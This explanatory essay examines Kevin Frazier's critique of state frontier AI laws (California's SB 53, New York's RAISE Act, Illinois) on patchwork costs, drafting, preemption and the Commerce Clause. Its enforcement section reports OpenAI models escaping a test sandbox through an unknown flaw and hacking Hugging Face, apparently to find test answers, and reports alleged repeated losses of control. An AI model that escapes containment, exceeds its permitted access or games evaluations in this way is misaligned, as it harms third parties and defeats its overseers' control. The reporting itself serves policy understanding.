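# Kevin Frazier's critique of California's SB 53 and other state frontier AI laws

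## Who is Kevin Frazier, and what do the California and New York laws require?

Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, believes that American states may regulate how people use artificial intelligence within their borders, but that Congress should regulate the development of frontier models, the most capable general AI models. He has criticised California's SB 53, the first state law on the safety of such models, but he is more worried that other states will copy it.

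Frazier stated this position most fully in testimony to a House Judiciary subcommittee on 18 September 2025, eleven days before SB 53 became law. *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (Frazier, 2025) calls frontier development "a national undertaking" and leaves deployment rules to the states, which would police unfair and deceptive practices, set standards for what public agencies buy, and require disclosures in particular settings. He also told the subcommittee that threats to national security and economic stability put frontier regulation "squarely and exclusively" within national authority, which is a claim about what states have the power to do as well as about who would regulate better.

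Frazier sounded milder in *Welcome to the AITX Community AI Policy Update*, a newsletter for Austin's AI developers written shortly before the governor signed SB 53. He called the bill the "least bad bill" he had seen from the states on frontier AI. He wrote that the law might not hinder innovation much by itself, but if other states copied it, developers could soon face a tangle of related and differing requirements, which critics of state AI laws call a patchwork. In January 2026, according to Texas Law's *Kevin Frazier in the Media*, he predicted a flood of state bills with different definitions and mandates, enough to prompt federal action.

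Frazier makes three separate complaints: that a particular law is badly designed, that many state laws together are costly, and that states lack the authority to pass them. One can accept some of these and not others. In *Sen. Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who hosts a podcast with Frazier, doubts that states should decide how companies build frontier models but sees no legal bar to California doing so.

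### Frazier's posts

Frazier moved from St. Thomas University College of Law in Miami to the University of Texas School of Law in the summer of 2025. Texas Law's *Meet Our New Faculty, Part II* (2025) introduced him as the school's first AI Innovation Fellow and the director of its new AI Innovation and Law Program. In Texas Law's *Building the AI Future* (2025), Frazier called the program "emphatically not fear-based" and said that other law schools were more concerned with constraining AI.

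He is also a senior editor at Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, and co-hosts *Scaling Laws*, its joint AI policy podcast with Texas Law. He previously worked for Google, Verily, Cloudflare and the governor of Oregon, and was a research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI. According to Texas Law's *Kevin Frazier* page, he also founded a working group of scholars that helps AI companies with their internal governance, including Anthropic, one of the developers that the state laws cover.

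His think-tank posts have changed during the debate. The Cato Institute (2026), which promotes limited government and free markets, announced on 6 February 2026 that Frazier had joined as an adjunct research fellow. He was already a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that champions emerging technologies. The Civitas Institute's *Kevin Frazier* lists him as a senior fellow there too. In early 2026, the author's note to *Rapid Response*, a podcast episode on SB 53 (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2025), listed both the Abundance and Cato posts. By August, it listed only Lawfare and Texas Law. His current Texas Law profile mentions neither Abundance nor Cato, so those fellowships may have ended.

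### California's SB 53

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law was SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco. It would have required developers to assess risks and put safeguards in place before releasing a model, required outside audits, and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on firmer evidence. He then appointed a working group, and Wiener wrote its recommendations into SB 53. On the podcast with Frazier, Wiener said that SB 1047 was a liability law and SB 53 is largely a transparency law.

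Newsom signed SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and a frontier developer as anyone who trains or starts to train such a model. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) reported in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that outside analysts thought only a few models were over the computing threshold, though other major laboratories were close to it.

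Nearly everything in the law turns on "catastrophic risk", and the definition has two parts. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. And the harm must come about in one of three ways:

- the model helps someone create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
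- the model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a generally useful summary, lists the casualty threshold and the three routes as four alternatives, which would make the law much broader than it is. Singer and Phillips-Robins read the definition as requiring both the threshold and one of the routes. Their reading excludes a frontier model's bad forecast that cost investors two billion dollars, as well as a model that escaped its developer's control with no prospect of mass harm.

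Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they test their models for catastrophic risk, what protections they apply, how they secure the models against theft and how they would respond to an incident. The framework must also cover models that only the company's own staff use, including the risk that such a model gets around internal oversight. Companies must review the framework every year and publish any change, with reasons, within thirty days. The statute lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets each company set its own standards. Once a company has published a framework, it must follow it. It is less clear how much this demands of an unwilling developer. Rozenshtein told Wiener that he and Frazier had wondered whether a company could comply by announcing that it had no safety policy at all. Wiener said it could, but that he expected embarrassment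 to deter nearly every company from trying.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, covering basics such as the model's intended uses, languages and terms of service. Large developers must also include the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and details whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Assessments of risk from internal use go to California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months according to Frazier's summary, and stay confidential.

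The same office receives reports of critical safety incidents. A developer must report an incident within fifteen days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Frazier's newsletter gave unauthorised access to a model as an example of a reportable incident, but Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that the law covers only incidents that cause death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, or cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A developer would not have to report the theft of a model that had so far hurt nobody. The office may also accept reports made under a federal scheme in place of California's if it judges the federal standards equivalent.

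SB 53 also protects whistleblowing by employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law, which Wiener considers a real improvement on the older California rules. Employers may not retaliate, and employees can sue if they do. Large developers must set up an anonymous channel for such reports. A late round of amendments removed the whistleblower protection for contractors, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Only the state attorney general can seek that penalty.

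In his signing statement, Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states while Congress had no comprehensive framework, the outcome Frazier had just warned about.

### New York's RAISE Act as amended

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it. In her memorandum, she complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments, which made the act less strict, on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes them as bringing the act into line with California's. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Descriptions of the act from 2025 often concern the earlier version, which was replaced before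 it took effect.

The amended act uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, as well as California's definition of catastrophic risk. It applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts universities engaged in research. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework, while all frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report incidents. The act includes no whistleblower protection.

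Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that it has occurred, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. The limit drops to 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

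New York has also set up an office to run the scheme, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first full-time appointment in September 2026. On 10 November the office opened a portal where large frontier developers must register by 1 January, giving their ownership structure, business addresses and contacts. They must renew the filing at least every two years and share the cost of running the program. The department can fine a company up to $1,000 a day for breaking these filing rules. It can also write rules under the act and may consider further reporting requirements, so the duties could grow without a new vote of the legislature.

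The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the main duties and up to $3 million for later ones. Private citizens cannot sue under the act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

Illinois has since also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Illinois law starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

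### Preemption and the dormant Commerce Clause

There are two main ways in which federal authority could defeat laws like these, and they work quite differently.

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can state in a statute that it displaces state rules. Courts can also infer preemption when nobody could obey both laws at once, or when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left the states no room. Wiener accepts that Congress could preempt state frontier AI laws in this last way, but said in October 2025 that it had come nowhere near doing so. SB 53 itself preempts local law by barring California's cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

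The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long held that this grant also limits what states may do to interstate trade, even where Congress has not legislated, and this implied limit is called the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts usually strike down a state law that discriminates against out-of-state businesses. They usually uphold a law that treats all businesses alike, unless its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive in relation to the local benefit. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), who write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that opposes many state AI bills, emphasize the burden test in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*.

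*Baldwin v. G.A.F. Seelig* (1935), which Frazier cites in his testimony, illustrates the doctrine. New York had set a minimum price for milk and barred a dealer from selling milk bought for less in Vermont. The Supreme Court held that New York could not in effect set the price of milk in another state. Lawyers call a law that controls conduct outside the state's borders extraterritorial regulation, and they disagree about how far the Constitution forbids it when the law does not discriminate. Congress would have to vote to preempt a state law, but a judge can strike one down under the dormant Commerce Clause if someone sues. Congress can also pass a statute that permits states to do what the doctrine would otherwise forbid.

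## What does Frazier find wrong with the laws as written?

Frazier's most detailed criticism of a state frontier AI law concerns a version of New York's RAISE Act that never took effect. In *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, written while the legislature was still considering the bill, Frazier (2025) argued that its methods did not suit its purpose. He has said much less about the drafting of SB 53, and mostly in milder terms.

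### The case against New York's original bill

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Frazier thought the aim was laudable. But he thought a law should set predictable rules, have a capable and uniform enforcer and, above all, achieve its aim, and that the bill failed on all three.

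Before releasing a model, a developer had to adopt a written protocol of "reasonable protections and procedures" that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm". Frazier objects that nobody knows what those words require. Courts routinely apply a reasonableness test to doctors and engineers, but in those cases they can look at what competent practitioners usually do. Researchers and AI companies have proposed many safeguards for frontier models but haven't reached a consensus, so judges would have to choose among them.

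The bill also barred developers from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Frazier questions how a developer could determine this before release, since a model may have unforeseen properties and interact unpredictably with other AI systems. He expects companies to protect themselves with ever longer test reports, a kind of "accountability theatre" that burdens medium-sized firms disproportionately.

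Frazier worries as much about who would interpret the laws' wording. Attorneys general are short of staff and technical expertise, and he predicts that a stretched office would pursue small laboratories rather than big ones with top lawyers. He points out that California's privacy agency missed its rulemaking deadlines and delayed enforcing some provisions. He also says that state judges get little training in technical subjects, which he saw as a clerk at the Montana Supreme Court. Because courts follow earlier decisions, a mistaken reading in the first few cases could last for years.

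The bill set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Frazier thinks a rich laboratory might treat them as a cost of doing business, while a small one might not survive them. Companies just below the threshold would also have to spend money preparing to comply. The bill could therefore reduce competition for the companies most likely to build ever more powerful models. It also required a yearly audit by an independent third party, and Frazier doubts that there were enough qualified auditors. If other states copied the requirement and their courts interpreted it differently, he thinks each laboratory might need separate auditors for different states.

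Frazier's strongest objection is to the vague wording, and Governor Hochul made much the same complaint when she signed the act. His argument about fines is weaker, since setting fines as a share of revenue would resolve both parts of it. His argument about capacity applies to the federal government as well as the states, because federal judges are also generalists and the word "reasonable" would be just as vague in an act of Congress. A federal law would spare developers fifty sets of interpretations, but that advantage concerns the number of laws rather than how they are written. Frazier ends the article by calling for a centralised approach, though most of his evidence supports better drafting by any legislature.

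### SB 53, from August to October 2025

Frazier first attacked SB 53 in August 2025, while it was pending. *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy*, which he wrote with Adam Thierer for the R Street Institute, argued for federal action. They gave SB 53 only a few sentences and thought a different California bill, on automated decisions, was probably the most disruptive. Citing the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, they warned that SB 53 would apply to all "large developers", and that nobody could tell who those were until the attorney general decided.

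This objection was weaker than it seemed. In July, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had already described a revenue threshold of $100 million in addition to the computing threshold. The final law raised the revenue figure to $500 million. It also leaves later changes to the legislature, which receives annual recommendations from the state's Department of Technology.

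By September Frazier was telling Austin's developers that the bill "carves out startups". In his newsletter *AI Policy Update #3*, he called it the "least bad bill". He wrote in its favour that policy staff at the largest laboratories would say they already did many of the things it required, and that more information from laboratories might lead to better policy. He left open how the state would enforce the law, how much of a burden it would be, and whether the information would help prevent what he called "speculative harms". He also repeated a complaint that whistleblower protections can discourage hiring and make it hard to dismiss disgruntled employees, but didn't say whether he agreed.

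The claim that laboratories already did most of this is truer of some than of others. Tran (2025) notes in *Governing Frontier AI* that Anthropic already published detailed risk assessments, while xAI had drawn criticism for opaque testing. Tran gives the 2024 backlash against OpenAI as a reason for the whistleblower rules. The company had pressed departing employees to sign agreements that would have stopped them from criticising it, even over public facts. Like Frazier, other sceptics softened. Several opponents of the vetoed SB 1047 praised SB 53, including the investor Martin Casado and the former White House adviser Dean Ball.

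Frazier and Rozenshtein (2025) discussed SB 53 on the podcast *Scaling Laws* two days after Newsom signed it, and Wiener joined them on the show later that month. Frazier asked him little about the law's drafting and much more about its reach. He noted that Californians object when other states try to apply their abortion laws to people elsewhere, yet the sponsors of bills like SB 53 openly hope to change how AI companies behave across the country. Wiener replied that imprisoning someone in another state for helping with an abortion is very different from regulating companies that do business in California, but he conceded that SB 53 has national effects. When Frazier asked whether some stage of AI development belonged to Congress alone, Wiener said that the Commerce Clause might set such a limit, but that states had broad power to protect their residents.

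Frazier then asked why California would do better than Colorado, which had repeatedly delayed its own AI act. Wiener answered that Attorney General Rob Bonta wanted to enforce these laws and that any company ignoring SB 53 would do so publicly. He predicted "pretty good compliance", with some disputes over what companies could redact as trade secrets, but admitted that enforcement would be harder because private citizens cannot sue.

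Rozenshtein raised a free speech problem. Under *Zauderer*, a Supreme Court case from the 1980s, governments may compel businesses to disclose "factual and uncontroversial" information, but a company might argue that its views on catastrophic risk are neither. He suggested in reply that SB 53 only makes companies report what they have done, and a company that has done nothing can report that. The loophole he and Frazier had noticed may therefore help the law survive in court.

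### What the final laws kept

Legislators removed or reduced most of the features that Frazier criticised in 2025.

| Objection | Version it addressed | Does the final law still have the feature? |
|---|---|---|
| "Reasonable" and "appropriate" safeguards are undefined | RAISE Act, June 2025 | No. Large developers write their own safety framework and must follow it |
| Developers cannot know whether a model poses an "unreasonable risk" | RAISE Act, June 2025 | No. Neither state's law has this ban on release |
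| Qualified auditors are scarce | RAISE Act, early June 2025 | No. Neither state's law requires an outside audit |
| Fines are too small for large laboratories and ruinous for small ones | RAISE Act, June 2025 | In part. New York cut them to $1 million and $3 million; California's maximum is $1 million per violation |
| Attorneys general and state judges lack expertise | RAISE Act, June 2025 | Yes, though New York has added a specialist office |
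| Nobody knows who is a "large developer" | SB 53, August 2025 | No. The test is 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in revenue |

The lower fines address only half of Frazier's objection. For the smallest company that can count as a large developer, the original $10 million fine would have been 2 percent of annual revenue, while a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent. California's penalties apply only to large frontier developers, as the law firm O'Melveny notes, so the fines are unlikely to ruin a company, but they are also less likely to deter one unless the state can count many violations.

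The coverage rules are clearer than they were. According to *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, New York's June 2025 text considered training costs of about $100 million as well as computing power, and extended to some smaller models that cost at least $5 million to build. California and New York now use the same fixed numbers, but these can become outdated as algorithms improve. The Reason Foundation says that algorithms often double in efficiency every 16 months. At that rate, after four years a developer could match a model at today's threshold with an eighth of the computing power, and the law would not cover the new model unless the legislature had changed the number.

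The same commentary expresses concern that companies will send the state summaries of their risk assessments every quarter even when nothing has changed. But the statute lets a large developer choose "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) in writing, according to the provision quoted on the agency's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

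### Is disclosure enough?

Supporters of SB 53 defend its modest requirements as a way to gather evidence for later laws. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe a dilemma in which governments may lock in rules that do not work if they act too soon, but may leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose what they do about catastrophic risk. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives the same rationale, as does the Reason Foundation, which is generally sceptical of regulation. The foundation prefers disclosure to technical mandates because the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour. Frazier thought New York's "reasonable" safeguards unworkable for the same reason.

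Some of the Carnegie report's contributors are not detached observers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the expert group whose recommendations shaped SB 53 and now works at Anthropic, while Michael Chen has joined the Office of Emergency Services. Still, the report openly acknowledges gaps, saying California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and must build its capacity to evaluate models.

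Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stronger safeguards, instead criticises the law as too weak. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* calls it a good first step but says it provides no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises. The attorney general would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. The law also doesn't require the promises to be adequate. SB 53 doesn't oblige a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use, and a company can drop a commitment by publishing a new framework without it. Newsom's expert group had written that "transparency alone is insufficient" and called for independent verification, and Newsom said that the law "does a little, not enough".

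ARI considered the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 the better model because it required reasonable safeguards and barred releases that posed an unreasonable risk. Those are the provisions Frazier most disliked. Both sides have a point. A legislature that sets a minimum before experts agree on one has to use general words and leave the details to courts, but if it lets companies set their own standards, a careless company can set them very low. New York first set a minimum and then switched to letting companies set their own standards, so much of Frazier's criticism doesn't apply to the final RAISE Act, but most of ARI's does.

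### Enforcement so far

In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation under the law. It said that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without following the company's safety framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, which under the framework brings extra safeguards against behavior such as sabotaging safety research or hiding abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for such independence. The attorney general's office would not say whether it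 was investigating.

The dispute shows that SB 53 moved the problem of vague standards out of the statute and into documents that the companies write. A judge hearing such a case would still have to interpret loose wording, which the defendant would have chosen.

A more serious test came in July, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in the one service connecting their test environment to the outside. They reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, apparently to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

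SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. Nobody had died or been injured, and KQED reads the law as also excluding the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the hack fell below the reporting threshold. Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. By September, Pho reported, he was saying that Newsom should have accepted the original bill.

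This is awkward for the law's supporters, because the law was meant to gather evidence about dangerous models but did not require disclosure of the clearest evidence yet. That evidence also makes Frazier's phrase "speculative harms" look outdated. Companies did have to report other incidents, but the public cannot yet judge how useful those reports have been, because the Office of Emergency Services will not publish its first anonymised summary until 2027.

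OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. The company wanted the law to require tighter cybersecurity and monitoring of models for serious incidents during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, a technology executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that large companies could absorb the cost of such measures but their competitors might not be able to. Frazier had made the same argument about New York's bill a year earlier.

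Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August. He subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued the company on 16 November. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

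The title page cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter because the unfair competition law allows claims based on breaches of other statutes. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. There is no sign that the state has yet fined anyone under SB 53.

The lawsuit counts against Frazier's prediction that a short-staffed attorney general would target small companies, since Bonta's first big case is against one of the largest. But it is a single case in a state with unusually large resources, so it is weak evidence of what a smaller state would do. Frazier's doubts about judges remain untested, though a state court in San Francisco will now have to decide whether a frontier developer's safeguards were adequate.

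ARI's criticism has held up better. The figure of 80 losses of control became public because the attorney general investigated after another company discovered an attack. Outside checks might also have found weak supervision earlier. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

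The Reason Foundation had warned that if disclosure produced only paperwork, legislators might turn to stricter measures. Around the start of December 2026, Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to slow down AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. The article describes the bill's limits on development as "speed limits". Such a law would be much further from Frazier's "least bad bill" than SB 53 is.

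## Do separate state laws burden the whole country, and does the Constitution forbid them?

Frazier and Thierer made their case against a patchwork of state laws in May 2025, before California or New York had passed a frontier AI law. Legislators had introduced 1,000 AI bills in just over four months, most of them in the states. In *1,000 AI Bills*, Frazier and Thierer (2025) complained that some of these bills defined artificial intelligence differently and had conflicting definitions of a developer, a deployer and a distributor. Courts in each state would also have to interpret open-ended terms such as "reasonable care" and "high-risk".

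They thought these costs would most burden small companies and open-source developers, who have few lawyers. When Frazier later testified at the September House hearing, he cited research on legal costs by Engine, a group that represents startups (House Judiciary Committee, *AI at a Crossroads*, 2025). The research found that changing a privacy policy might cost $6,000 in legal fees for a company with a monthly budget of about $55,000.

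### A thousand bills and three frontier laws

The 1,000 figure includes AI bills of every kind, and most bills fail. By July 2026, states had introduced nearly 1,200 and enacted 150, about one in eight, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). The states that introduce the most bills do not pass the most. UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* reports that many bills in New York, New Jersey and California get stuck. Texas, Maryland and Georgia passed the most AI laws over five years, and California was not in the top ten.

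Few of the new laws concern frontier models, and only California, New York and Illinois have comprehensive frontier AI laws. Companion chatbots were the most common subject in 2026, with more than 100 bills, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). Eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control passed laws that year on these chatbots or similar products.

A startup that sells a companion chatbot may therefore face a patchwork of state laws, but the frontier laws are not part of it. Engine's typical startup has a budget of about $660,000 a year, while most of the frontier duties begin at $500 million in revenue. The startup also could not afford to train a model above the computing threshold. The frontier laws could still hurt it indirectly if they delayed the models it buys from larger companies or raised their prices.

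Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is even for AI laws in general. The Institute for Family Studies reviewed the state laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 and found a growing consensus that could serve as a model for a federal law. *AI Policy Contagion*, from Thierer's think tank, the R Street Institute, instead describes several patchworks, each on a different subject, and warns that some states are now combining frontier mandates with rules on children's safety online. If that continues, counting only the three existing frontier laws will understate the requirements developers face.

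### How far the frontier laws differ

The California and New York bills could have ended up further apart. In July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that both bills, along with one in Michigan, would require major developers to publish safety protocols. But New York's bill had its own definitions of a large developer and of the harm it aimed to prevent. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the bill could have led to meaningfully different compliance regimes in the two states.

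Governor Hochul's amendments removed most of these differences, often by copying California's text. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) conclude in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* that states had not passed many conflicting laws, at least for frontier AI. Like California, New York lets officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The three laws have "nearly identical definitions, requirements, and enforcement mechanisms", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. In an October 2026 comparison for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, John Bailey also describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI calls mandatory transparency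 the right starting point for such a fast-changing technology.

OpenAI's position has shifted too. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators in May 2025 that it was hard to imagine complying with fifty sets of rules. Frazier and Thierer quoted him to support their argument. By the time Illinois passed its bill, OpenAI had endorsed the states' shared approach as the basis for a national standard, which it called "reverse federalism".

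Some differences remain:

| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Urgent deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
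| Outside audit | No | No | Yes, every year |
| New whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

The audit is the most important of these because Frazier fears that developers would need separate auditors for different states. So far only Illinois requires an audit, and its auditors will check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). If another state adopted the same test, one audit might satisfy both. Developers would need separate auditors if a second state chose its own measures or disqualified the auditors that Illinois accepts.

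The duty does not begin until 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), so nobody yet knows what it will cost. But the duty shows that states can start from the same text and still add to it. The three laws are similar because legislatures chose to make them so, and any later legislature can choose otherwise.

### One incident, three deadlines

Suppose that in 2027 a large developer loses control of a model and the model injures someone. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March, the company has good reason to believe this has happened, and nobody is in immediate danger.

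New York's 72-hour period starts with that reasonable belief and ends at 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March. Illinois also allows 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate Democrats, so its deadline is the same if its period starts at the same moment. California allows 15 days from discovery, which makes its deadline 16 March.

A report that the company sends to all three states by Thursday morning meets all three deadlines. If someone were in imminent danger, the company would have to report by 9 a.m. on Tuesday in all three states. In California, that urgent report goes to law enforcement, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

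The company still has to send its ordinary report to four offices and include whatever each one requires. California's statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires it to say whether the incident involved internal use of a model, for example. For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, most of this extra work is clerical.

LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the state laws do not specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence developers must keep. States could fill that gap in incompatible ways, which would complicate what happens after a report. They could also cooperate. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that they share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already have.

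A company can satisfy different states' deadlines by meeting the shortest one, but their training rules may be impossible to reconcile. For example, one state could require developers to remove research on dangerous viruses from their training data, while another could require them to include it so that models can help design vaccines. No single model could comply with both laws, so a company would have to train two models or leave one of the states.

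Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, described a case between these extremes at the September hearing. In his example, one state requires no testing, another requires some, a third lists 27 areas that developers must test and a fourth lists 35. Neil Richards, a law professor who opposed broad federal preemption, admitted that complying would be "very challenging". But a company could probably still comply, because it could test every area on both lists and none of the states forbids testing. The burden would depend on how much the lists overlapped and how much each test cost.

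### Frazier's constitutional argument

In the reporting example, the company meets the three-day deadline everywhere because New York and Illinois require it, even if it is based in California and most of its customers live elsewhere. Frazier objects to states having this kind of influence even when the burden is small. His testimony combines an argument about national matters with arguments about state borders and democratic consent.

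Frazier begins by claiming that Congress alone is responsible for matters affecting the country's economic and political stability, and that its failure to act does not allow states to step in. His main example is that AI makes biological weapons easier to build. He supports the principle with writings by Hamilton and Madison and with legal scholarship, but cites no court decision for it.

This is the weakest part of his legal case. The Constitution bars states from a few activities, such as coining money, but on most subjects they can legislate until Congress overrides their laws. Representative Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat, told the hearing, "I am a quilt person, I like patchworks," and noted that states regulated child labour, minimum wages and pollution before Congress did.

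Raskin also cited Justice Louis Brandeis's description of the states as laboratories of democracy. Frazier answered that people forget Brandeis's condition that an experiment not put the rest of the country at risk. He thinks California's bills fail this test because they could slow AI progress everywhere. Representative Kevin Kiley, a California Republican, similarly thought that experiments made little sense for something "we only get one shot at", though he saw some merit in SB 53's incident reports and transparency about safety.

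Brandeis was writing in dissent, so his condition is not a binding rule. Frazier's use of it also leaves out the risk of having no rules. If a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon, a state that did nothing might also endanger its neighbours.

Frazier argues that a large state has no more authority beyond its borders than a small one. He notes that Virginia had about a fifth of the population at the founding but no more right than Delaware to direct national affairs. He cites Supreme Court decisions on the equal sovereignty of the states, including *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013). But that case was about whether Congress could impose special voting rules on only some states. It did not decide how far one state's business regulations may affect people in another.

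Frazier's point about consent is easier to agree with. If California changes how companies train their models, Texans will use the resulting models without having voted for anyone who wrote the law. He accepts that California's emissions rules already have similar effects, but thinks AI is different because delaying it could deprive people of better education and healthcare. That is a reason for Congress to act, but it does not establish that a court should strike down every state law with large effects elsewhere.

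Richards replied that such effects can be good for everyone. He said state laws on privacy and data breaches made people willing to trust online businesses, which helped the technology industry grow while Congress did little.

Frazier would settle these questions by letting states regulate how AI is used but not how it is developed. He did not apply this distinction consistently at the hearing. One bill he criticised covered AI companions for children, which is a matter of use. He objected that it would let California decide for the whole country how a chatbot should answer a child who asks about Santa Claus.

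### Pigs and training runs

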